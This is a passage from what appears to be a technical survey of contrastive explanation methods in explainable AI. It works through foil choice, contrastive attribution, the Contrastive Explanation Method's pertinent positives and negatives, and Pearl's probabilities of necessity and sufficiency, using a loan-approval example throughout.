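The remaining contrasts are between things that could both have happened, as with Smith and Jones. Lipton thinks Jones stands in for Smith himself in a world where he stayed healthy, which nobody can observe. Petri Ylikoski similarly calls the second case a surrogate. Gijsbers objects that the members of a contrast class always exclude each other, and that the paresis question is a request for two explanations: why Smith fell ill instead of staying well, and why Jones stayed well instead of falling ill. He calls the pair a "contrast of parallels" because the same generalisation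 answers both. In his example, the generalisation is that people with untreated syphilis, and no others, get paresis.

Gijsbers knowingly ignores chance here, but it affects how good the two explanations are. The explanation of Jones's good health is perfect, but the explanation of why Smith fell ill instead of staying well is weak, because few people with syphilis get paresis. Lipton's account avoids this problem because it doesn't require a separate explanation of Smith's illness. The dispute matters less for a classifier that always gives the same output for the same input, because one exact rule then covers both cases, and applying it to each is much the same as finding the difference between them.

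### Another outcome, or another case

Miller wanted a definition of contrastive explanation that would fit any AI system. His opening example is an algorithm that correctly labels a photograph as a crow. If someone asks why, a reasonable answer is the beak, feathers, wings, feet and colour. If someone asks why the label was "crow" instead of "magpie", most of that list is useless, since a magpie has a beak and feathers too. A good answer would mention a difference, such as the white in a magpie's plumage.

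Miller formalized this using the structural causal models of Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. In these models, equations set each variable's value from the others, so one can override a variable and calculate what would follow. In a model of a classifier, the input features cause the output. Miller notes that this holds even though, in nature, having eight legs does not make an animal a spider, because genes determine both how many legs it has and whether it is a spider.

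His worked example classifies small animals from five features.

| Type | Legs | Stinger | Eyes | Compound eyes | Wings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 8 | No | 8 | No | 0 |
| Beetle | 6 | No | 2 | Yes | 2 |
| Bee | 6 | Yes | 5 | Yes | 4 |
| Fly | 6 | No | 5 | Yes | 2 |

In the definition Miller adopts from Halpern, a cause is a minimal set of facts such that changing them, possibly while holding some other variables at their actual values, would have prevented the outcome. A partial cause is any part of such a set. A contrastive cause is a pair ⟨X = x, X = y⟩, where X = x is a partial cause of the fact and X = y would be a partial cause of the foil in some other situation that the model allows. The values x and y must differ for every variable in X, and the pair must be as large as these conditions allow.

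For "Why a bee rather than a fly?", the definition pairs the bee's stinger with the fly's lack of one, and the bee's four wings with the fly's two. The bee's six legs, five eyes and compound eyes also cause the output "bee", but the explanation omits them because a fly has them too. If the foil is a beetle, the explanation also includes the number of eyes, and if the foil is a spider, it includes all five features. Miller also uses the example against Temple, arguing that someone who knows only that the animal has four wings can't give the full cause of the output "bee" but can still explain why the output was not "fly".

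Miller calls questions like these counterfactual, because the foil is an outcome this case might have had. He distinguishes them from "bi-factual" questions, such as why the algorithm labelled one image a bee and another a fly, where both outcomes occurred. The two cases may come from different versions of a model, as when a lender retrains its classifier and an applicant asks why last year's acceptance is now a refusal. Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber had drawn a similar distinction in 2002, with a separate category for changes over time.

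| Comparison | Loan question |
|---|---|
| Another outcome for the same case | Why did the bank refuse me rather than accept me? |
| A different case | Why did the bank refuse me but accept my colleague? |
| The same case at another time | Why did the bank refuse me this year but accept me last year? |

The distinction matters most for models with only two outcomes. If the applicant's foil is acceptance, all three of her features qualify under Miller's definition. Her low income is a cause by itself, and the missed payment and the lack of a previous loan are partial causes, since removing both would reverse the decision. Naming the only other possible outcome therefore does not narrow the explanation, but comparing her with the colleague on the same pay does, because it rules out income.

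Miller knew of no work in explainable AI on bi-factual questions, although people do ask them. In a study he cites of an AI system for intensive care, some clinicians wanted to see past patients with similar symptoms but not necessarily the same diagnosis.

Even a question about two named people can be ambiguous. Borg and Bex, in *Modeling Contrastiveness in Argumentation*, consider "Why did John get a loan and Harry did not?" The answer could concern John alone, such as that he earns more than 100,000, or it could involve both men, such as that only one loan was available and John came before Harry. They also point out that fact and foil need to be related, so it makes little sense to ask why John has a disease while one's cat does not.

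### Subtracting one class's scores from another's

Attribution methods can answer contrastive questions with a small change. A classifier with several classes computes a raw score for each class and picks the highest. Instead of explaining the score of the class it picked, one can explain the difference between that score and the foil's. For Shapley values calculated with the same baseline, additivity means that this is just a subtraction:

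φᵢ(P rather than Q) = φᵢ(P) − φᵢ(Q)

Suppose a classifier computes a weighted sum of three features of an animal in a photograph: a beak, feathers, and being black all over. The photograph shows a crow, which has all three, and the baseline has none. Each feature's attribution is therefore its weight.

| Feature | Crow | Magpie | Cat | Crow rather than magpie | Crow rather than cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
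| Beak | 2 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 4 |
| Feathers | 3 | 3 | −3 | 0 | 6 |
| Black all over | 1 | −2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 6 | 3 | −4 | 3 | 10 |

The ordinary attribution for "crow" ranks feathers first and colour last. Colour accounts for the whole difference between a crow and a magpie, because the beak and feathers contribute equally to both classes and cancel out. If the alternative is a black cat, colour cancels out instead, and the beak and feathers account for the whole difference.

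The subtraction should use the raw scores, not the probabilities derived from them. In the usual kind of classifier, the difference between two raw scores is the logarithm of the odds between those two classes, so a difference of 3 makes "crow" about 20 times as probable as "magpie". Each probability also depends on the scores of all the other classes, so subtracting probabilities brings back comparisons with classes outside the question. Methods that report only the size of an effect need the class scores subtracted before they compute attributions, because subtracting two sizes afterwards gives a different result.

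These scores are closer to Van Fraassen's idea of favouring than to the Difference Condition. They show how strongly each feature of the crow favours one label over another, but they do not describe a magpie, so someone still has to add that a magpie would have had white patches. The Contrastive Explanation Method, covered in the next section, looks for such missing features directly. A score of zero is also easy to misread, because features that do not separate the crow from a magpie can still separate it from a cat. In the example, only the beak and feathers do this, and without them the animal would score 1 as both a crow and a cat.

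With two classes, subtracting the foil's output doesn't change how the features rank. The loan model's output for "accept" is 1 minus its output for "refuse", so taking the difference only doubles every score. The foil has to be used as the baseline instead. Using the colleague on the same pay reduced the score for income to 0 and left the other two features with 0.5 each. With the better-paid colleague who has missed a payment and borrowed before, income scores 1 and the lack of a previous loan scores 0, an answer that the Difference Condition alone did not give. An attribution method therefore has one setting for each of Miller's questions, with the subtracted output specifying another outcome and the baseline specifying another case.

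Researchers first developed contrastive attribution for language models in the early 2020s. Alon Jacovi and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, projected a text classifier's internal representation of a text onto the direction that separates two labels, which keeps only the information that helps to choose between them. Kayo Yin and Graham Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, applied the idea to predicting the next word, where there are tens of thousands of possible foils. A model that continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" has to choose a verb, put it in the plural and make sense, and ordinary attribution mixes the evidence for all three. Asking why it chose "are" rather than "is" isolates the choice of plural. Yin and Neubig found that contrastive scores identified the grammatically relevant words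 better than ordinary scores did.

Subtracting one output score from another has since become routine in research on how language models work internally. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Kevin Wang and colleagues, 2022) traced how a small model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". It measured each component's effect on the difference between the scores for "Mary" and "John", which cancels out anything that raises both names' scores equally.

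Contrastive explanations may add little on ordinary text classification. Oliver Eberle and colleagues (2023), in *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, compared contrastive and ordinary explanations on four datasets and found that they largely agreed. People asked to mark the words that showed someone's occupation also changed their choices little when the task named an alternative occupation. A short biography may contain few words that suit both a nurse and a physician, which would leave little shared evidence for a contrastive explanation to cancel.

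### Separating what differs from what is shared

Miller complained that most algorithms for "why not?" questions only find a change that would have produced the foil, without setting out how the causes of the two outcomes differ. Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues (2025), in *Why this and not that?*, make that difference the output. Their method describes the two cases by formulas S and S′, where S has property φ and S′ has property ψ. It then looks for three more formulas: θ for what is special about the first case, θ′ for what is special about the second, and χ for the context they share. With ⊨ for "guarantees" and ¬ for "not", these must satisfy

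S ⊨ θ ∧ χ ⊨ φ ∧ ¬ψ

S′ ⊨ θ′ ∧ χ ⊨ ¬φ ∧ ψ

Many triples qualify, so the method chooses the one that mentions features the fewest times in total and breaks ties in favour of a longer χ. The shared part, χ, can provide context that the explanation needs. For example, "cannot fly" does not distinguish a cat from a dog, but an explanation of why one animal is a cat and another a dog may need it to rule out crows.

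The loan example shows what this adds. For the applicant and her colleague on the same low pay, a shortest solution is

θ = M, θ′ = ¬M ∧ ¬N, χ = L

Both have low incomes. The applicant has missed a payment, while the colleague has not missed one and is not new to the bank. The answer cites one fact about the applicant but two about the colleague because one problem is enough for a refusal, while a person on low pay gets the loan only if both are absent. Attribution scores can't distinguish this rule from one that refuses only people with both problems, because M and N would score 0.5 each under either rule. Replacing M with N in θ gives an equally short solution, so the contrast alone does not determine whether to cite M or N.

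When the questioner names another outcome but no other case, Geibinger and colleagues offer two versions of contrastive explanation, which can give different answers. In their example, a classifier calls a bird a pelican if it has a pouch under its beak, and a seagull if it has no pouch, is small, and has either a grey wing or both a white body and webbed feet. The bird in question is large and white, with a pouch, webbed feet and no grey wing. The first version is based on the smallest difference from the actual bird, so the explanation is that it would have been a seagull if it had been small and had no pouch. The second is based on the shortest reasons for each label, so the explanation is that a seagull would have been small, had a grey wing and had no pouch. It includes the grey wing because that is a shorter reason than a white body and webbed feet, even though this bird already has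 those. The first version is probably what most people want, and it corresponds to the minimal change sets covered in a later section.

The framework can also compare two whole categories without referring to a particular case. Its main limitation is that explanations are hard to compute. Geibinger and colleagues proved that the basic problems are Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which computer scientists believe makes them harder than NP-complete problems. They built a prototype and tried it on three case studies. It needs a classifier expressed as a logical formula, which suits a lender's written rules much better than a large neural network.

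### Finding the foil a person has in mind

All of these methods take the foil as given, but people often leave it out of their questions. As the story goes, a journalist asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, and Sutton replied, "That's where the money is." Alan Garfinkel used the story in 1981 in an early case for contrastive explanation. He observed that Sutton's reply explains why he robbed banks rather than other places. The journalist presumably wanted to know why he robbed anything. An explanation system can make the same mistake by giving a true explanation for a foil the user didn't have in mind.

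The simplest remedy is to let people name the foil. MYCIN, an early medical expert system, accepted questions of the form "Why didn't you do X?" This works when there are a few familiar alternatives, such as diagnoses, but less well when people do not know the alternatives or when there are tens of thousands of them. Yin and Neubig found groups of foils for which a language model relied on similar evidence, so a system might offer a few kinds of contrast to choose from instead of a list of words.

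If the person doesn't name a foil, the system has to choose one. The class with the second-highest score is convenient ("magpie" for the photograph of the crow), but the class the model scored closest to its prediction may not be the one the person has in mind. Miller's survey of the research suggests using what the person expected instead, because people tend to ask why when something surprises them. A system could look for evidence of that expectation in the output it gave the same person last time, in what it told someone similar, or in the answer the person entered before seeing the prediction. For example, if a doctor has already recorded a diagnosis of flu, the system could use flu as the foil.

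A guess about which comparison the applicant has in mind can still be wrong, so a system should state the one it used. If it tells her, "Compared with other applicants on your income, the main differences are your missed payment and your lack of a previous loan," she can reply that she had someone else in mind. She can't correct the comparison this way if she gets a list of scores with an unstated baseline.

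Sometimes the right response is to reject the foil. Miller holds that when a system could never have produced the foil, the explanation should be that the foil is infeasible. Van Fraassen would similarly correct a question that rests on a false assumption. Suppose the applicant asks why the bank refused her instead of offering a smaller loan. The model in the example can only accept or refuse, so nothing about her income or her record explains why she got no such offer. The bank should tell her that a smaller loan was never an option.

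## The Contrastive Explanation Method: features that must be present or absent

*Explanations based on the Missing* (Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues, 2018) proposed the Contrastive Explanation Method (CEM) to explain neural networks by what an input lacks as well as what it contains. CEM searches for missing features, such as the white patches that set a magpie apart from a crow.

### Flu, pneumonia and a missing guarantor

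A patient with a cough, a cold and a fever could have either flu or pneumonia. If the patient has no chills and isn't coughing up sputum, a doctor will probably diagnose flu. Dhurandhar and colleagues call the cough, cold and fever pertinent positives and the chills and sputum pertinent negatives, terms they borrow from medicine and criminology.

CEM defines a pertinent positive as a minimal set of present features that is enough for the prediction when everything else is blank. A pertinent negative is a minimal set of absent features whose addition would change the prediction. The explanation is that the model predicted this class because the first set is present and the second is absent.

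Pertinent negatives differ from features with negative attribution scores, though the two are easy to confuse. A negative score usually marks something in the input that counts against the prediction, whereas a pertinent negative is something whose absence supports the prediction, as the absence of chills supports a diagnosis of flu. Dhurandhar and colleagues argue that someone who asks why a model chose a class mainly wants the evidence for it. That may be true of a patient, but a doctor checking for a misdiagnosis would also want the evidence against it.

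The loan applicant already has all three features in the model, so the example needs another one. Suppose the lender never refuses anyone who has a guarantor, a person who promises to repay the loan if the borrower doesn't. With G for having a guarantor, the rule becomes

refuse = L ∧ (M ∨ N) ∧ ¬G

The applicant has no guarantor. One applicant in ten has a guarantor, independently of the other features. Adding one would reverse the refusal, so the missing guarantor is the pertinent negative. The pertinent positive consists of her low income and either the missed payment or the lack of a previous loan. Either pair is enough for a refusal when the other features are blank, so either can serve as the pertinent positive under the definition.

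| Feature | Shapley score, all-absent baseline | Shapley score, population baseline | Role in CEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low income | 0.67 | 0.45 | In the pertinent positive |
| Missed payment | 0.17 | 0.06 | In the pertinent positive, or the next one is |
| No previous loan | 0.17 | 0.06 | In the pertinent positive, or the previous one is |
| No guarantor | 0 | 0.07 | Pertinent negative |

With the all-absent baseline, the missing guarantor scores 0 because the baseline applicant doesn't have one either. With the population as baseline, a tenth of the people who would otherwise be refused have a guarantor. Learning that this applicant has none therefore adds 0.1 × v(S), where v(S) is the refusal rate under the old three-feature rule. Four features give weights of 1/4, 1/12, 1/12 and 1/4 for sets of none, one, two and three, so

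φ(no guarantor) = 0.1 × [1/4 × 0.41 + 1/12 × (0.82 + 0.5 + 0.5) + 1/12 × (1 + 1 + 0.5) + 1/4 × 1] = 0.07

This score is slightly higher than the missed payment's and less than a sixth of income's. It is proportional to the share of applicants who have a guarantor. If half of them had one, the score would be 0.36, and if none did, it would be 0, even though finding a guarantor would get her the loan in every case.

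### One search that adds and one that removes

CEM finds each set by minimising a formula with several penalties. Let x₀ be the input, t₀ the class the model chose, and δ a change to the input. To find a pertinent negative, CEM looks for the δ that minimises

c · f(δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + γ‖x₀ + δ − AE(x₀ + δ)‖₂²

and δ may only add to the input. The first term makes the prediction change:

f(δ) = max{score of t₀ − highest score of any other class, −κ}

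where the scores are those of the altered input x₀ + δ. Suppose an image scores 8 as a "3" and 6 as a "5", so that f is 2. If a change raises the score for "5" to 9, the difference is −1 and the prediction has changed. The margin κ determines whether the search gains anything by going further. With κ = 0, f can't fall below 0, so there is no reward for making the image an even clearer "5". With κ = 5, the search is rewarded until "5" leads by 5.

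The next two terms, together called an elastic net, keep the change small. ‖δ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute changes to the features, and penalising it tends to leave most features unchanged. ‖δ‖₂² is the sum of the squared changes, and penalising it discourages a very large change to any one feature.

The last term is meant to keep the altered input realistic. AE is an autoencoder, a network trained to compress typical inputs and reconstruct them. It tends to reconstruct unfamiliar inputs badly, so a large gap between an input and its reconstruction suggests the input is unlike the training data. CEM omits this term (γ = 0) when there is too little data to train a good autoencoder.

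For a pertinent positive, δ is the part of the input that remains, and the search may only remove things. CEM minimises

c · f′(δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + γ‖δ − AE(δ)‖₂²

f′(δ) = max{highest score of any other class − score of t₀, −κ}

with the scores now taken from δ alone, so the fragment has to keep the original class without help from the rest of the input.

Dhurandhar and colleagues adapted these formulas from methods for producing adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a classifier. Those methods can both add to an input and remove from it. CEM lets each search move in only one direction, so it can describe its results as features that are present or absent. This restriction doesn't make the results meaningful, since a few faint pixels that fool the network would also count as an addition. The autoencoder is the main safeguard against that.

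The solver is a standard algorithm called FISTA. In each cycle, it changes δ in the direction that most reduces the smooth part of the formula, then moves every component towards zero by a fixed amount, which sets the small ones to exactly zero. It then clips the result to the allowed range, so a search for additions can't remove anything, and carries some momentum into the next cycle. The experiments used 1,000 cycles for each of nine values of c, with c multiplied by ten whenever no cycle had reached the required class. CEM returns the δ with the smallest elastic-net penalty from the cycles that reached that class.

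### Digits, invoices and brain scans

The first experiments used images of handwritten digits, in which black pixels are blank. The network classified 99.4% of test images correctly. For one image of a "3", the pertinent positive was a set of pixels that still looked like a 3. The pertinent negative was a short horizontal line at the top, which would have turned the 3 into a "5". A line across the top of a "4" would have made it a "9".

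The autoencoder made the strokes thicker and the explanations easier to read. But the pertinent positives found without it used only a subset of the same pixels and gave the same level of confidence, so the more readable ones were not minimal. Dhurandhar and colleagues compared the pictures with those from LIME and from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), an attribution method that traces a prediction back through a network's layers. They judged the digit pictures by eye and did not test them on users.

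Experts assessed the explanations in a second experiment, on invoices submitted to a large corporation. A network sorted the invoices into low, medium and high risk using facts such as whether the vendor was registered with the company or had only a PO box. The experts judged whether each explanation was suitable for 15 invoices from each class.

| Method | Pertinent positives accepted | Pertinent negatives accepted |
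|---|---|---|
| CEM | 90.3% | 94.7% |
| LRP | 88.2% | No equivalent |
| LIME | 86.6% | No equivalent |

LIME and LRP don't produce pertinent positives, so their figures are for the features they scored as favouring the prediction. CEM led LIME by fewer than two invoices out of 45 and LRP by about one, which is too little to show that its pertinent positives are better. The figure for pertinent negatives is more interesting, although no other method was tested on them. It shows that experts found these absent features sensible, but not that they needed to be told about them.

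One of these invoices also shows how CEM chooses a foil. The network had rated it medium risk, and the pertinent negative was that the vendor was not on a list of forbidden parties. Being on the list would have made the risk high. The search went towards high risk because that class was nearer. Dhurandhar and colleagues count this as an advantage, but a vendor asking why the invoice wasn't low risk would be told why it wasn't high risk. Replacing "any other class" in f with the foil the vendor has in mind would fix this.

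In the third experiment, a neural network classified people as autistic or neurotypical from the strength of connections between 200 brain regions. The researchers explained its output for ten people, five from each class. For four of the five people classified as autistic, the pertinent positives mostly involved the visual network, and for all five the pertinent negatives mostly involved the default mode network, a set of regions that is active at rest. The pattern was reversed for the five people classified as neurotypical. LRP linked the visual network to only two of the five people classified as autistic.

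Dhurandhar and colleagues point out that these results agree with earlier research on autism. However, the classifier was right only about 61% of the time on a nearly even split, so explanations of its predictions are weak evidence about the condition. The reversal is also unsurprising, because in a single-layer network like this one, each connection always counts towards the same class. Connections that count towards "neurotypical" will tend to appear as pertinent positives for people in that class and as pertinent negatives for everyone else.

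Finally, the researchers fed the explanations back into the classifiers. On all three datasets, every pertinent positive kept the original class and every pertinent negative changed it. This 100% success rate is largely to be expected, because CEM selects each explanation from candidates that already meet these conditions. The test confirms that the code works, but an explanation could pass it and still be unhelpful or larger than necessary.

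### What counts as absent

A pertinent positive isn't always necessary or sufficient for a prediction, though Dhurandhar and colleagues describe the pertinent positives for digits as "necessary and sufficient". In the loan example, low income and a missed payment form a pertinent positive, but the missed payment isn't necessary, because the lender would refuse this applicant without it. The pair also isn't sufficient for every applicant, since someone with both problems and a guarantor gets the loan. It is sufficient only against a blank background, in which nobody has a guarantor.

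Mentioning the pertinent negative as well solves the problem here, because the lender refuses everyone who has a low income and a missed payment but no guarantor. It wouldn't solve the problem if the lender also accepted anyone who offered collateral. CEM would then report either the missing guarantor or the missing collateral, and an applicant who read the explanation as a complete rule would wrongly conclude that providing the other wouldn't help.

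CEM also needs a definition of an absent feature. Black is a reasonable choice for an absent pixel in an image of a white digit, but it is less clear what it would mean for a person to have no age. *Model Agnostic Contrastive Explanations for Structured Data* (Dhurandhar, Pedapati and colleagues, 2019) extends CEM to tables by giving each feature a base value that counts as absent. Ideally the user supplies this value. Otherwise, the paper's method, MACEM, uses the median for numbers and the most common value for categories, on the grounds that typical values are the least informative. To search over categories, it places them on a scale from 0 for the most common to 1 for a value that occurs only once. MACEM estimates gradients from the model's output probabilities alone, so it also works on decision trees and other models that don't provide gradients.

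In MACEM, "adding" a feature to form a pertinent negative means moving its value further from the typical one. For one refused applicant in a German credit dataset, the pertinent negative was more money in the current account, a lower instalment rate and no dependants. The last two count as additions because they are less typical, even though they sound like removals.

The choice of base values can also change the pertinent positive. In the loan example, 80% of people are new to the bank, so MACEM would treat being new as the absent value. If the base applicant has a higher income, lowering it is enough for a refusal, so the pertinent positive shrinks from two features to low income alone. The population is evenly split on income, but if slightly more than half had low incomes, the base applicant would have one too. The model would then refuse the base applicant, and the pertinent positive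 would be empty.

Artelt and Hammer (2020) argue in *Efficient computation of contrastive explanations* that an empty pertinent positive tells the user very little. They suggest giving only the pertinent negative in such cases or forcing some features to keep their original values. Their loan example shows that wording affects which half of the explanation a fact belongs to. A late repayment and a second credit card are pertinent positives, and an income that isn't above the required minimum is a pertinent negative. In the present example, "low income" is a feature the applicant has. If the bank recorded the same fact as the lack of an adequate income, it would move from the pertinent positive to the pertinent negative.

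MACEM did well against LIME in tests on five datasets. An expert in finance, who did not know which method had produced each explanation, judged 41 of 50 pertinent positives from MACEM reasonable and about 34 of 50 from LIME. For pertinent negatives, the counts were 39 and 15. The comparison was uneven, though, because LIME does not look for changes that would flip a prediction. The researchers created substitute pertinent negatives for LIME by resetting every feature it scored as favouring the prediction, and these changed the class less than half the time on every dataset.

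Comparing the explanations with the decision trees they explained showed that the pertinent positives tended to match features near the top of a tree, which affect many cases, while the pertinent negatives matched features lower down. If that is typical, different applicants will often get similar pertinent positives, but their pertinent negatives will be more specific to them.

Colour photographs have no obvious blank value. Brightening some pixels adds nothing recognisable, and brightening an object darker than its background would make it fade. In *Generating Contrastive Explanations with Monotonic Attribute Functions*, Luss, Chen and colleagues (2019) therefore defined addition in terms of concepts. For photographs of celebrities, they trained a classifier for each of 11 attributes, such as bangs or heavy makeup, and used a generator of realistic faces to search for an image with more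 of some attributes and no less of the others. In one example, adding brown hair, makeup and bangs turned a young, smiling man into an old, smiling woman.

This makes the explanations readable, but they are only as good as the attribute classifiers. The classifier for "oval face" was right 64% of the time, and an oval face was the whole explanation for one of the examples. The method also penalized removing things instead of forbidding it, so another woman was reclassified as a man partly because her bangs were removed. For images without labelled attributes, such as photographs of skin lesions, the researchers used interpretable features that a network had learned by itself. One lesion labelled a melanoma would have been classified as a harmless mole if it had been rounder, which is consistent with melanomas tending to be asymmetrical.

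Luss and colleagues also asked 200 people who worked in information technology to rate explanations of the celebrity photographs. Pertinent negatives got the highest ratings for usefulness, by a small margin. Pertinent positives did about as well as Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the regions a network responded to. But the pertinent negatives came with a description in words, while the other methods left people to interpret highlighted patches. The researchers suggest that this is why people preferred them, so the ratings may reflect the descriptions as much as the contrast. The study also measured whether people felt they understood the system, but did not test their understanding.

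### Pertinent negatives as counterfactual explanations

A pertinent negative is also a counterfactual explanation, and Artelt and Hammer make the connection exact. They write the search for a pertinent negative as

minimise ‖δ‖₁ subject to h(x₀ + δ) = y′

where h is the classifier and y′ is a class other than the original one. Substituting x′ = x₀ + δ turns this into the standard search for the counterfactual x′ closest to x₀. Any method for finding counterfactuals can therefore find pertinent negatives.

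Their formula allows any change, though, whereas CEM may only add features, so a pertinent negative is a counterfactual restricted to additions. The refused applicant has two counterfactuals that change a single feature, a higher income and a guarantor. CEM can report only the guarantor, because raising her income would remove a feature she has. This is an odd reason to leave out the higher income, which would be the more useful answer if she were about to get a promotion and knew nobody who would act as guarantor.

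The restriction is more useful for explaining than for advising. "You had no guarantor" gives her information that a list of her own features would have left out. An ordinary counterfactual search limited to changes she can make would be better for deciding what to do next.

Artelt and Hammer also object that CEM comes with no guarantees about its answers, which can depend heavily on the penalty weights. Their alternative treats the required class as a strict condition, so it doesn't need those weights. To find a pertinent positive, it first switches off as many features as it can. It then moves the remaining features back towards their original values, because the first step tends to shrink them. For linear classifiers, both steps become linear programs, which can be solved exactly and quickly. The method is less suitable for deep networks, which CEM was designed to explain.

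Researchers in formal logic have dropped the distinction between adding and removing features. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, a 2022 survey, defines a contrastive explanation as a minimal set of features that can be changed to alter the prediction while the others stay fixed, so no feature needs a blank value. The loan rule has three such sets: income alone, the guarantor alone, and the missed payment together with the previous loan. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) shows how to find a provably smallest set for some models that add up separate functions of small groups of features. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) applies the logical approach to images by erasing concepts from a network's internal representation. Its contrastive explanations are concepts whose removal changes the label, so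 they cannot include the magpie's missing white patches either.

Contrastive explanations can also compare two versions of a model, as when an applicant asks why the bank accepted her last year but not this year. Artelt, Hinder and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Explaining Model Adaptations*, compute the explanation for the same person before and after an update and measure how far the two differ. They do this even when both versions give the same prediction, because the reasons may have changed. For linear models, they proved that the angle between the smallest input changes that would alter each version's prediction equals the angle between the two models' weights. Suppose both versions reject another applicant, but the old one would have accepted her with a higher income and the new one would accept her only with a guarantor. The bank then learns that the update changed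 what matters for her.

### From text classifiers to language models

Sentences are harder to edit than tables because a small change can easily produce nonsense. *Let the CAT out of the bag* (Chemmengath, Azad and colleagues, 2021) uses an attribution method, Integrated Gradients, to find the words that matter most to a text classifier. A language model then generates replacements or insertions at those points, and the search keeps fluent edits that change the predicted class. For example, replacing "file" with "tax" in the headline "Movie Studios to sue illegal film file traders" changed its predicted class from science and technology to business. The method thus uses attribution scores to choose where to edit, then runs the classifier on the edited text to check whether the edit matters.

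The method, CAT, also reports which of 42 topics the edit added or removed. In the headline, the edit added entertainment and politics and removed cryptography. CAT changed the prediction for every text in the tests, usually with fewer edits than two earlier methods. In two studies with 75 volunteers in total, people guessed the original class of a headline more accurately from CAT's explanations than from those of the earlier methods. The earlier methods were also contrastive, so the studies don't show that contrastive explanations are better than attribution. Chemmengath and colleagues acknowledge that their search may miss a smaller edit.

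A chatbot's reply has no class to change, so *CELL your Model* (Luss, Miehling and Dhurandhar, 2024) instead uses a score that compares two replies, such as how likely the new reply is to contradict the old one or how much less helpful it is. Its method, CELL, looks for the smallest edit to the prompt that takes the score past a threshold. It splits the prompt into short pieces, masks some of them, has another language model fill the gaps, and sends each new prompt to the chatbot. It then continues from the edits that scored best. A simple version tries every piece in turn, while the main version keeps to a fixed limit on calls to the chatbot, which matters for long documents.

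In one example, a chatbot asked about "right-wing conservatism" replied that political trends are complex, but it gave the opposite answer when the prompt mentioned only "conservatism". CELL no longer distinguishes additions from removals and has no pertinent positive.

CELL was tested on 500 prompts about moral questions, using versions of Meta's Llama 3.1. It found edits that led to a less helpful reply for 88% to 95% of prompts and to a contradictory one for 58% to 79%, depending on the model and the length of the pieces. The edits were not always small, averaging between 16% and 32% of the words in the prompt.

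They also compared CELL with asking a language model to edit the prompt so that the reply would contradict the original. According to a classifier that detects contradictions, CELL succeeded at least 75% of the time and the simple request at most 15%. Some of this gap arises because CELL can try many prompts and choose among them using the same kind of contradiction score, while the simple request gets one attempt. Chance may also help CELL, since a chatbot can contradict itself when given the same prompt twice. CELL's success rate rose to about 84% at settings that made the replies more random. Running the original prompt several times would show how many of the contradictions were due to the edit.

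In these tests, a language model judged which edited prompt was closer in meaning to the original, and favoured CELL's 51% to 61% of the time. No people took part. Luss and colleagues note that earlier studies asked participants to predict a classifier's output from its explanation, but argue that this would be pointless for chatbots because nobody can predict their replies. People could still try to predict something simpler, such as whether a particular edit would make the chatbot refuse to answer.

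Asking a model to write its own contrast has become more common since then, because it needs no search. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested whether models' edits changed their own later decisions. Keeping the original prediction in the conversation worked best in 12 of 20 combinations of dataset and model. Asking for reasons first tended to produce smaller edits that were closer to the words people had marked as important. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model judging film reviews, agreement with people's choices rose from 0.44 to 0.58. These edits did not always best reflect the model's behaviour, so a contrast that looks sensible to a person still needs to be checked by running the model on the edited input to see whether its answer changes, a check that CEM passes by design.

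## Necessary and sufficient features

A refused applicant who asks what would have reversed the bank's decision wants to know which features were necessary for it. If she asks what was enough to get her refused, she wants a sufficient set of features, which guarantees a refusal whatever the other features are. Under the original loan rule, without the guarantor, her low income (L) was necessary for the refusal but not sufficient. Either the missed payment (M) or the lack of a previous loan with the bank (N) was enough when combined with the low income, so neither was necessary.

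### But-for causes and actual causes

A but-for cause is something without which the outcome would not have happened. The applicant's low income passes this test. Her other two problems fail it, because if either were removed, the other would still be enough, with her low income, for the loan to be refused. Taken literally, the test implies that neither problem contributed, although an applicant with the same income and neither problem would have got the loan.

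Halpern and Pearl defined "actual cause" partly to deal with cases like this. Under the version Miller uses, in which any variables held fixed keep their actual values, low income is a cause by itself and the other two features form a joint cause. An older version also allows the fixed variables to take hypothetical values. In *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) apply the older version to a small model with the same structure as the loan rule, and each of the three features is a cause by itself. The missed payment qualifies because it would have decided the outcome if the applicant had borrowed from the bank before. It therefore contributed under both versions, as part of a cause in Miller's and as a whole cause in the older one.

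Holding other variables fixed makes a difference when the outcome depends on intermediate steps. In *Causal Explanations and XAI*, Beckers (2022) describes a company that hires applicants only if neither Billy nor Cindy rejects them. Billy rejects everyone who is religious, and Cindy rejects everyone who is not. Nobody gets hired whether or not they are religious, so a but-for test finds no discrimination. But if we hold Cindy's decision fixed and change a religious applicant to a non-religious one, that applicant gets the job. Beckers therefore recommends actual causation over but-for dependence for judging whether a model is fair.

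Actual causation is less useful for choosing what to tell the loan applicant, because all three of her features qualify.

### Pearl's probabilities of necessity and sufficiency

Pearl also defined necessity and sufficiency as matters of degree:

- The probability of necessity is the chance that the outcome would not have occurred without the feature, among cases that have both the feature and the outcome.
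- The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature would produce the outcome, among cases that have neither.

Every refused applicant has a low income and would have got the loan otherwise, so low income has a probability of necessity of 1. Among refused applicants who are new to the bank, 90% have never missed a payment and would have got the loan if they had borrowed from the bank before. Among refused applicants who have missed a payment, only the 20% with a previous loan would have got the new one if they had paid on time.

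The probability of sufficiency concerns accepted applicants who have not missed a payment, who make up 54% of the population. They include the 9% of the population with low incomes and a previous loan, whom the bank would refuse if they missed a payment. The probability of sufficiency is therefore 0.09/0.54, or 0.17.

| Feature | Probability of necessity | Probability of sufficiency | Shapley score, population baseline |
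|---|---|---|---|
| Low income | 1 | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Missed payment | 0.2 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| No previous loan | 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.06 |

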